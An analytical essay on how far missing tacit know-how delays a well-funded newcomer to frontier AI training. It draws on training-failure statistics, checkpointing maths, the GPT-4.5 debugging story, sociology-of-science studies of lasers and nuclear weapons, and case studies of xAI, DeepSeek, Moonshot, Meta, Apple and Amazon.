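Some labs have reportedly tried letting each expert choose its tokens, which keeps the load even. But an expert's choice of one token can then depend on later tokens, which don't exist yet when the finished model generates text. According to a rumour in the notes on Patel's site, this caused the disappointing performance of Meta's Llama 4. Most remedies for instability become public, often within months of their discovery, but the skill of diagnosing a new fault quickly is much harder to publish.

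### Surviving failures

Training of Llama 3.1-405B on 16,384 GPUs was unexpectedly interrupted 419 times in 54 days, or about once every three hours. Faulty GPUs caused 148 of the interruptions, GPU memory 72, software bugs 54, and network switches and cables 35. At the same rate per chip, a training run on 614,000 H100s would be interrupted about every five minutes. Interruptions may be more frequent than that, because *TrainMover* (2024) cites another Meta figure, 7.9 hours between failures for a job on 1,024 GPUs, which is six times the failure rate per chip.

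After a failure, the whole cluster normally goes back to the last checkpoint. Saving too often wastes time on saving, and saving too rarely means losing more work. The standard rule for the best interval is

T = √(2 × δ × M)

where δ is the time one save takes and M is the average time between failures. Saving takes up a share δ/T of the time, and each failure destroys half an interval's work on average, which is a share T/(2M). The total is lowest when the two are equal.

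*From Detection to Recovery* (2026) reports that on a cluster of 504 GPUs, a save took 18 seconds and failures came every 56.2 hours, so the best interval between saves was 45 minutes. *Every Activation Boosted* (2025) derives the same rule for choosing the interval for a trillion-parameter model, whose developers saved every 48 minutes.

The rule ignores the time the cluster needs to restart, which matters far more in a large cluster. If R is the restart time, the share of time left for useful training is

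M × (1 − δ/T) ÷ (M + T/2 + R)

The table applies this to four clusters, assuming 18-second saves and Llama's failure rate per chip.

| Cluster | Time between failures | Best interval | Useful time, 10-minute restart | Useful time, 3-minute restart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16,384 H100s (Llama 3.1-405B) | 3.1 hours | 11 minutes | 90% | 93% |
| 35,000 Rubins | 87 minutes | 7 minutes | 83% | 89% |
| 152,000 Rubins | 20 minutes | 3.5 minutes | 58% | 74% |
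| 614,000 H100s | 5 minutes | 1.7 minutes | 26% | 46% |

The first row is close to what Meta achieved. In the last row, with ten-minute restarts, 100 days of training would take more than a year. But *SPARe* (Lee, Chen and colleagues, 2026) estimates that a restart at 600,000 GPUs could take over an hour, because every chip has to re-establish its connections. The cluster would then train for only about 6% of the time. A buyer with a choice should prefer the newest chips, because it would need fewer of them and so fewer could fail.

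Saving the model's state faster helps only a little in the largest clusters. *Checkmate* (2025) describes a method that copies gradients as they cross the network and adds almost no delay, but the cluster still has to restart after a failure. Methods that keep most of the cluster running are more useful. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (2026) describes one that divides the cluster into groups of several thousand GPUs, each with its own copy of the model. When a GPU fails, only its group stops to recover. On 98,000 GPUs, this cut the delay from ten minutes to three and raised useful training time from 44% to 80%.

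Lee and colleagues go further and give each group some of its neighbours' work as well, so that the remaining groups can fill in for one that fails. This takes two to three times as much computation, so it is worthwhile only when restarts take up most of the time. They have tested it only in simulations.

Some faults don't stop the run. Meta recorded six cases in which hardware silently produced wrong results. At the same rate per chip, the H100 cluster would have about four a day, and each could spread to the whole model through the averaged gradients. Google makes training exactly repeatable so that engineers can replay a step and find the machine that gave a different answer. Power is another problem, because demand at the site can drop by tens of megawatts in an instant when thousands of GPUs pause together. For the H100 run, the drop could be hundreds of megawatts, and a grid operator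 would want to know about it beforehand.

Software for saving checkpoints and restarting automatically is now standard, but a team on a shared machine may not be able to use it fully. *Salamandra Technical Report* (2025) explains that the developers of Salamandra, a Spanish model, had to resubmit their job by hand after every interruption. Once other users had joined the cluster, each new job also had to wait for enough free nodes.

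The methods for the largest clusters are public too, but it is hard to tell which is best. *FailBench* (2026) found no earlier study that compared them on the same cluster with the same faults, and it offers free software for making that comparison. The companies that run more than 100,000 chips have presumably made their own comparisons, but most are private.

### Choosing the text

The basic steps of preparing text are well known. Developers remove duplicates, discard spam and broken pages, and use small models to pick out well-written or informative documents. Deciding how much of each kind of text to include is harder. For Llama 3, Meta trained small models on different mixtures and predicted how a large model would do on each. It settled on about 50% general knowledge, 25% mathematics and reasoning, 17% code and 8% text in languages other than English.

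Meta kept adjusting its training data mixture during the run, adding more mathematics, non-English text and recent web pages, and cutting back on sources it had found to be poor. The K2-Horizon team changed its mixture almost halfway through its largest run, adding web text and replacing some source code with explanations of how to reason about code.

Meta also tests new data cheaply by taking a half-trained model with 8 billion parameters and training it on another 40 billion tokens, 30% of them from the new source. By the formula C = 6ND, one test takes 1.9e21 FLOP, which costs less than $3,000 in rented computing. But in Meta's mathematics experiment, the gain at 8 billion parameters disappeared at 405 billion. A team that relied on this test alone could spend months collecting text that does not improve its largest model.

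The K2-Horizon team tried to avoid this by choosing its data mixture based on predicted scores at full scale, and ended up with more web text than it would otherwise have used. It also released its pretraining data, about half of it written by models, and the programs that produced the data, so a newcomer can start from a complete recipe. DeepSeek publishes less. Its V4 report describes removing automatically generated pages and favouring scientific papers, but gives no proportions. The developers of the leading closed models keep their mixtures private.

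### GPT-4.5 and the bug that was easy to ignore

In April 2025, OpenAI's engineers discussed training GPT-4.5, and Lockwood's notes quote them. Amin Tootoonchian, OpenAI's chief system architect, said the company couldn't have trained the model with the software it had used for GPT-4. No single cluster was large enough, so OpenAI had to split the run between several. Training was slow at first, and the engineers kept fixing problems while it ran. The projected finishing date, once about two years away, gradually became realistic.

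One fault crashed the run only once every hundred or thousand steps. Tootoonchian called it "something very easy to dismiss", since the team could have restarted each time, but they kept looking for the cause as a matter of discipline. Weights & Biases' *OpenAI opens up about Pre-training GPT-4.5* traces the fault to torch.sum, PyTorch's ordinary function for adding numbers. The faulty function rarely ran because OpenAI had written its own code for most operations and used PyTorch's versions only in unusual cases. The bug could also produce wrong results without an error message, and the engineers had to work hard to isolate it.

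The team also had to decide which warnings to ignore. Somebody asked how often the loss curves looked really bad but turned out to be fine, and was told "probably about half the time". On a large cluster, investigating false alarms would waste a lot of money on rent, but ignoring a real problem might mean training for weeks on corrupted numbers. No published rule covers this. Engineers seem to learn it by watching training runs, and the people who have watched the largest ones work for a handful of companies.

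Once a team has solved such problems, repeating the work is far easier, which is why Alex Paino guesses that five to ten people could retrain GPT-4. Weights & Biases attributes this to the system OpenAI built for GPT-4.5, which is private. K2-Horizon's code, data and logs may be the nearest public equivalent, but pretraining its largest model took about 2.1e24 FLOP, a thousandth of what the hundredfold run would need.

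## How far does missing know-how hold back a well-funded newcomer?

Missing know-how would probably delay a well-funded newcomer by a few months to two years. The delay should be short if the newcomer hires people who have worked on very large training runs and lets them practise on rented chips while it builds its own site, roughly as xAI did. It will be long if a model it trains fails and the newcomer has to start again, as Meta did after Llama 4.

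### The case for a lasting barrier

Sociologists of science made this argument long before anyone trained a language model. In 1971 Harry Collins visited British laboratories that wanted a new kind of gas laser, the TEA laser, which a Canadian defence laboratory had announced the year before. The equipment was cheap, at £500 to £2,000, and someone who had already built the simplest version could build another in a few days. Yet Collins found nobody who had built a working one from written sources alone, although several had tried (*The TEA Set*, 1974).

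The laboratories that succeeded had visited, telephoned or exchanged staff with a laboratory that already had a working laser. Of the 12 transfers of knowledge that Collins traced, four involved someone moving for a long stay. People twice tried to learn from a go-between who had all the details but had never built the laser, and they failed both times.

Secrecy was part of the problem. A member of the Canadian team admitted that its articles contained enough to prove it had built the laser but "never enough to enable anyone else to do it". The experts also didn't know everything that mattered. One laboratory's laser worked because of a property of its transformer that everyone had thought unimportant, and a Canadian noticed this only because he had seen so many lasers. Another laboratory could not machine its electrodes to the exact curve its advisers had given it, while an American team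 used aluminium banister rail with complete success.

Collins (2001), in *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire*, describes a much longer delay. Western laboratories took about 20 years to repeat Russian physicists' measurements of how well sapphire crystals keep vibrating. Collins attributes at least part of that delay to missing tacit knowledge.

*Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (MacKenzie and Spinardi, 1995) makes the same argument about far bigger projects. It claims that if nuclear weapons designers stopped work and trained no successors, the world would in a sense have uninvented the bomb. According to MacKenzie's *Knowing Machines*, Robert Oppenheimer thought in 1942 that about six theorists could solve the theoretical problems of bomb design, but three years later his laboratory at Los Alamos had some 3,000 technical staff.

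| Programme | Time to first test | What the designers started with |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 3 years (1942–45) | published physics |
| Soviet Union | 4 years (1945–49) | a spy's detailed description of the American bomb |
| Britain | 5 years (1947–52) | over twenty people who had worked at Los Alamos |
| France | 5 years (1955–60) | people who had made bomb materials but not bombs |
| China | about 9 years (1955–64) | Soviet training and some shredded notes on design |

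None of the later programmes was faster than the original, even with access to the plans. If training a model is similar, a rich newcomer could read every paper, hire clever people and still spend years rediscovering what OpenAI's engineers learned from their own runs.

### The case that it leaks within months

Berhane's *Model Maker Moats* compares ideas in AI to medicines without patents, which are expensive to discover but easy to copy. The leading companies constantly hire from each other, one person can take an idea with them when they leave, and California doesn't enforce most agreements that stop employees from joining a competitor.

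Recent history supports him. OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024 without explaining how it had trained it. Four months later, DeepSeek released R1, which had similar scores in mathematics and programming, and published its training method. Moonshot's Kimi K2, released in July 2025, used much the same design as DeepSeek-V3, released seven months earlier. Moonshot trained K2 with a version of Muon, an algorithm for updating parameters that the independent researcher Keller Jordan had put online the previous December. Moonshot reported no loss spikes in 15.5 trillion tokens.

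Stanley (2025), in *Will Giant Companies Always Have a Monopoly on Top AI Models?*, argues that the ability to train models is "spreading outward" from the companies that first had it. He relied partly on the view that larger pretraining runs had stopped producing worthwhile gains, which no longer holds after OpenAI's results in 2026. His other reasons still hold, namely that anyone can use free collections of text and that reinforcement learning can work with a fairly simple set-up.

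Even the laser study offers some evidence that good teams can rediscover things quickly. A British and a French laboratory were never more than six months behind the Canadians on an advanced version of the laser, and Collins attributes their progress largely to their own work.

### Where lasers and bombs are a poor guide

The comparison with laser building holds for diagnosing faults. OpenAI's engineers could not have warned a newcomer about the faulty adding function that crashed GPT-4.5's training, just as the laser builders could not have warned each other about the electrical transformer.

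It fails for anything that people can put in a file. According to Physics Today's *Learning to build the bomb*, Spinardi and MacKenzie themselves count computer files as explicit knowledge, which people can store and copy. Training code and a model's parameters are computer files, and the copies are exact. Bomb makers never had that advantage, because two weapons made to the same design could differ with the skill of the machinist or the batch of explosive. (Copied training code may still run badly on a cluster it wasn't written for.)

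Training teams also get much faster feedback than nuclear weapons designers did. They see the loss after every batch and can run hundreds of small experiments before the full-size run, whereas nuclear tests were rare and destroyed the instruments.

The dates in the table also exaggerate the role of know-how, because most of these countries had to produce their own plutonium or enriched uranium too. MacKenzie warns that for this reason, and because the countries differed in money and urgency, the dates can't show how many years it takes to design a bomb. A newcomer to AI, by contrast, can buy or rent chips that another company has made.

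With the hydrogen bomb, by contrast, the United States took seven years to get from its first atomic test to its first hydrogen bomb test, while three of the four countries that followed took three to five. MacKenzie suggests that tacit knowledge matters most for the first step. By analogy, a team that has already completed a training run of 1e26 FLOP should find the next increase easier than its first.

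### Six companies

| Company | Money | Chips | People | Time and result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| xAI | about $12 billion raised by the end of 2024 | 100,000 H100s in September 2024, 200,000 by February 2025 | founders from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and others | 23 months to Grok-3, then the largest known run |
| DeepSeek | a hedge fund's profits | 2,048 H800s for DeepSeek-V3 | about 150 researchers and engineers, mostly trained in China | 17 months to V3 |
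| Moonshot | over $1 billion raised in early 2024 | not disclosed | a founder who had worked with Google and Meta researchers | 28 months to Kimi K2 |
| Meta | $39 billion of capital spending in 2024 | about 600,000 H100-equivalents planned for the end of 2024 | an experienced team that had lost many of its first members | Llama 4 disappointed in April 2025 |
| Apple | $9 billion of capital spending in 2024 | about 50,000 ageing GPUs in 2023, plus rented Google TPUs | led by a former head of AI at Google | turned to Google's Gemini in January 2026 |
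| Amazon | $83 billion of capital spending in 2024 | Nvidia chips and its own Trainium | hired the founders of the start-up Adept in 2024 | Nova models since December 2024, behind the leaders |

All three newcomers took between one and a half and two and a half years from their founding to produce a model that came close to the leading ones in tests.

### xAI's fast start

The Next Web's *Elon Musk is tearing xAI down to build it back up. Again* dates xAI's launch to March 2023, with 12 co-founders. The team trained smaller Grok models while the company prepared Colossus, its cluster in Memphis. xAI's *Our gigafactory of compute* gives 122 days for construction and another 92 for the expansion to 200,000 GPUs. The same page gives 276 days from breaking ground to full size, 62 more than the two phases combined, but still well under the 24 months forecast for construction alone.

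xAI saved time by moving into an empty Electrolux factory and running gas turbines on the site until it had enough power from the grid. It also bought other companies' experience. Dell helped to assemble the machine, as Tom's Hardware's *xAI Colossus supercomputer with 100K H100 GPUs comes online* reports, and Nvidia worked on it as well. Training began 19 days after the first rack arrived. Colossus is therefore good evidence that a rich company can buy the know-how for building a cluster.

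xAI also trained Grok-3 quickly, launching it less than six months after switching on the cluster. Epoch AI estimates that Grok-3 took about fifteen times as much computation as Grok-2. Grok-3 is the best single piece of evidence that a newcomer can do a record-breaking run without years of delay.

xAI then had trouble staying level with the leaders. In March 2026 Musk wrote that the company "was not built right first time around". By then nine of the 11 other co-founders had left, along with about a dozen senior engineers, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Elon Musk admits xAI 'wasn't built right' as only 2 co-founders remain*. Musk also admitted that Grok trailed its competitors at programming and aimed to catch up by the middle of the year (The Decoder's *Elon Musk admits xAI "was not built right first time around"* has the details).

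xAI sought the missing skill at Cursor, which makes programming tools. It hired two of Cursor's senior staff, and in July it released Grok 4.5, the first model it trained with Cursor (Moon, 2026, *SpaceXAI launches Grok 4.5, its first built with Cursor's help*). In August the next version tied with Claude Opus 5 on one index of agent tasks, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Grok 4.6 ties Claude Opus 5 atop the Agentic AI benchmark* (2026), so xAI caught up on that index after only a short delay.

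By November xAI was behind again. Musk himself said Grok 4.8 was "not as good" as Claude Opus 5.5, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Admits Grok 4.8 Is 'Not as Good' as Anthropic Rival* (2026). xAI had planned to release Grok 5 in the first quarter of 2026, but it had not appeared by early December, according to 凤凰网's *Grok 5，究竟能有多强？* (2026). Musk thinks Grok 5 may overtake Opus 5.5 within a few months, but he has been wrong about its dates before.

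Software was one cause of the delay. Engineers spent six to eight months rewriting xAI's programs for training, reinforcement learning and inference, with help from people who had written software for SpaceX's rockets and satellites. EconoTimes' *Musk Says Grok 4.8 Enters Reinforcement Learning Before Limited Rollout* (2026) reports that the programs they replaced included JAX, Google's free toolkit for training models. Three years after it started, xAI evidently didn't have training software it was happy with, though the new software may turn out to be better.

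The loss of so many founders is a more likely cause of xAI's problems than a shortage of chips, and that loss is partly a failure of management. According to 凤凰网, xAI's parent company, SpaceX, has agreed to supply Anthropic with computing power from about 325,000 Nvidia GPUs. Anthropic has the better model even though it rents machines from its competitor, but it may use many of them to serve customers rather than to train.

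### DeepSeek and Moonshot

DeepSeek is the strongest evidence that a newcomer doesn't need famous recruits, since it relied mostly on people trained in China. But it had a head start. High-Flyer, the hedge fund that owns it, had built a cluster of about 10,000 Nvidia A100s before the first export controls, so some of its engineers had years of practice before DeepSeek formally began in July 2023. The 17 months in the table therefore understate how long DeepSeek took. DeepSeek put the cost of V3's final training run at $5.6 million in GPU rental, and said that this excluded earlier research and experiments.

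For its size, Moonshot's Kimi K3 is about as good as any model a newcomer has made. By the rough estimate given earlier, it took no more computation than GPT-4, yet in Moonshot's own tests it beat GPT-5.6 Sol on just over half the benchmarks. Either Moonshot knows nearly as much as the American labs about how to get a good model out of a given amount of computation, or it took a shortcut by distilling Claude, as the White House science adviser alleges, or both.

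As of late 2026, both companies make some of the best open models, which trail the best closed ones by some months. Neither has shown that it can run a single job on close to 614,000 H100s, which is 300 times the number of GPUs used to train DeepSeek-V3.

### Rich companies that struggled

Meta had money, chips and an early start. It released two Llama 4 models in April 2025 and previewed a third, Behemoth, with 288 billion active parameters. Programmers found the released models weaker than Meta's test scores had suggested, and Meta never released Behemoth. By Meta's figures, Behemoth trained on at least 30 trillion tokens, which takes at least 5.2e25 FLOP. The 32,000 GPUs used to train it could do that in about 48 days at the speed Meta reported, and they were a small part of Meta's fleet, so a shortage of chips was not the problem.

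In 2025, SemiAnalysis blamed several technical choices, including a new way of limiting how far back the model looked in a text and a change of expert routing partway through training, as well as faults in Meta's own web crawl. It also thought Meta had not tested its choices carefully enough in small experiments. If so, Meta lacked know-how even though it had successfully trained Llama 3.1-405B a year earlier. By 2025, it had also lost 11 of the 14 people who wrote the first Llama paper.

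The second American weapons laboratory, at Livermore in California, had similar trouble. When it opened in 1952, its staff could read everything Los Alamos had written, but MacKenzie describes how its first two bombs fizzled in 1953, the first so badly that it left its tower standing. Livermore had chosen a new design instead of copying Los Alamos, and Meta likewise changed several things at once. Foreign programmes, several with more cautious designs, seem to have succeeded at their first tests. A newcomer to very large training runs would be safer copying a design that already works.

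Meta responded with its 2025 hiring campaign. The new lab launched the Muse family of models in 2026, about a year after the failure, but the strongest public models still come from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

**Apple** is a weaker test, because it never really tried to train a frontier model. The New York Times reported in 2025 that Apple's AI chief had asked for many more chips in early 2023, and that Tim Cook had approved an increase before the finance chief cut it by more than half. The AI team had to rent computing power from Google and Amazon. Apple also lost Ruoming Pang, who led its work on foundation models, to Meta in July 2025. Six months later, Apple agreed to base its next models on Google's Gemini. A late start, too few chips and caution about spending explain most of Apple's difficulties, so nobody can tell how well its engineers would have done with 100,000 GPUs.

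**Amazon** had the chips but gave much of its best computing power to Anthropic, in which it has invested $8 billion. Amazon sells Anthropic's Claude to its cloud customers, so it earns money from a frontier model without training one. Its own Nova models came late and have never been among the leaders. Missing know-how may have held them back, but Amazon also had less reason than Meta to keep trying.

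Of the three, Meta is the only clear example of missing know-how holding back a company with enough chips, and even there it is hard to separate from bad management. Berhane traces this difficulty to how large labs decide which changes to accept. Separate teams write tests for mathematics, programming, legal advice and so on, and the lab accepts a change only if it improves the model overall. Somebody has to decide what to do about a change that improves mathematics by 5% but worsens travel planning by 10%. A company learns to make such decisions over years, and no single recruit can bring the whole procedure with them.

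### How know-how spreads

Know-how spreads mostly through people who change jobs. Three researchers from Meta and Google DeepMind founded the French company Mistral in April 2023 and released a good small model that September. Anthropic's founders came from OpenAI. But recruits have to leave behind their old employer's code, data and experimental results, and companies sue if they suspect they haven't. In 2025, for example, xAI sued a former engineer, accusing him of taking secrets about Grok before a planned move to OpenAI. In the laser study, only people who had built the laser could teach others to build it, which suggests that a newcomer needs the engineers who kept a large training run going more than it needs the executive they reported to.

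Everyone gets papers and open recipes at the same time, and K2-Horizon's recipe is far more complete than anything the laser builders published. But the recipe comes from a much smaller training run, so it can't include fixes for faults that appear only on very large clusters.

Distillation, or training on a stronger model's answers, can work very well. When DeepSeek published R1, it reported that a 32-billion-parameter model it had trained on R1's answers scored 72.6% on a hard mathematics contest, while a similar model trained only by reinforcement learning scored 47%. R1 itself scored 79.8%, so distillation cheaply reproduced most of its skill in a smaller model.

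Distillation would help much less with pretraining. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and another Chinese company, MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fake accounts to hold over 16 million exchanges with Claude. If each exchange yielded 2,000 tokens, the total was about 32 billion tokens, or 0.04% of the text the hundredfold run needs. Copying a model's answers also doesn't reveal how its developer trained it, and a newcomer that wants to surpass every existing model has no better model to copy. American labs now hide their models' full reasoning and block suspicious accounts, which makes distillation slower and more expensive.

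Stolen documents can contain details that no recruit could remember. In January 2026 a jury in San Francisco convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of stealing documents about Google's AI chips and the software that runs its clusters. A thief who got a model's parameters could use the model at once, but would learn little about training the next one. Berhane imagines a state whose spies have obtained every algorithm and all the data, but which still has to work out the right mix of text and the right order of the training steps. The Soviet bomb designers similarly had a detailed description of the American bomb, but their leader, Yuli Khariton, said they still had to repeat all the calculations and experiments.

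### Does secrecy slow this down?

The leading companies publish much less than they used to. OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4 left out the model's size, hardware and training data. Stanford's Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores companies on what they disclose, fell from an average of 58 out of 100 in 2024 to about 40 in 2025, though the researchers also changed the questions. The Financial Times reported in 2025 that Google DeepMind was waiting six months to publish papers it considered strategic. Google presumably thinks a six-month lead is worth having and a much longer one is unrealistic.

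DeepSeek worked out OpenAI's reasoning method in four months, even though OpenAI had kept it secret. Secrecy probably protects know-how about very large training runs better, because an outsider needs a very large cluster to check a guess. Chinese companies still publish detailed reports, which makes up for some of what American companies now withhold. Jordan Schneider, host of the ChinaTalk podcast, expects secrets to keep leaking out of the top labs and open models to stay somewhat behind closed ones, and so far he has been right about both.

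### What nobody can copy

No one is known to have completed a training run of 2.1e27 FLOP, so a newcomer can't hire people who have done it or steal their logs. Every developer would have to learn something new, but some are much closer to being able to do it than others.

| Developer and run | Estimated FLOP | Increase needed |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra | 9.4e26 | 2.2 times |
| xAI, Grok-3 | 4.6e26 | 4.6 times |
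| Meta, Behemoth | 5.2e25 | 40 times |
| Moonshot, Kimi K3 (rough guess) | 2.2e25 | 95 times |
| K2-Horizon, the open recipe | 2.1e24 | 1,000 times |

Some of these developers may have done larger training runs since. Musk said in April 2026 that xAI was training models with 6 trillion and 10 trillion parameters, and 凤凰网 notes that their active parameter counts and training compute are still unknown. Even the 10-trillion-parameter model may use less than a hundred times GPT-4's training compute. If one parameter in eight is active and xAI trains it on 100 trillion tokens, multiplying six by the active parameters and the tokens gives 7.5e26 FLOP, or 36 times GPT-4's compute.

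For OpenAI, the remaining step is small compared with the fifteenfold step xAI made from Grok-2 to Grok-3. Its engineers would still run into new faults, especially on older chips, because the run would then need six times as many machines as xAI had in 2024. A newcomer would face the same faults with less practice at finding them. This disadvantage would be smaller on 35,000 Rubin chips, since several companies have already run larger clusters.

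### How long the delay might be

The delay caused by missing know-how is the extra time a newcomer needs compared with an experienced lab that has the same money and chips. The cases provide only a rough estimate of this delay.

| Newcomer | Closest case | Likely delay from missing know-how |
|---|---|---|
| Hires about 20 people with experience of large runs while it builds or books a site | xAI up to Grok-3 | 0 to 6 months |
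| Has strong engineers, but few or none from a very large run | DeepSeek, Moonshot | 6 months to 2 years |
| Trains a full-size model that fails | Meta after Llama 4 | at least another year |

The first estimate is low because learning and building can overlap. xAI took 23 months to reach Grok-3, but its team spent most of that time practising on smaller models while the company raised the money and built the cluster. The second is higher because DeepSeek and Moonshot took 17 and 28 months to reach training runs several hundred times smaller than 2.1e27 FLOP. They would need more practice on large clusters, though they wouldn't have to relearn what they already know.

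These estimates may be too optimistic, since newcomers that succeed attract more attention than those that fail. Inflection AI raised $1.3 billion in 2023 and planned a cluster of 22,000 H100s, but Microsoft hired its founders and most of its staff in March 2024. MacKenzie's warning about bomb programmes also applies here, because money, urgency and luck differed from case to case.

The time it takes to build a site also helps a newcomer that starts now. If OpenAI or Anthropic completes a hundredfold run in 2027, some of the engineers who did it will probably have changed employers before the new site opens at the end of 2028.
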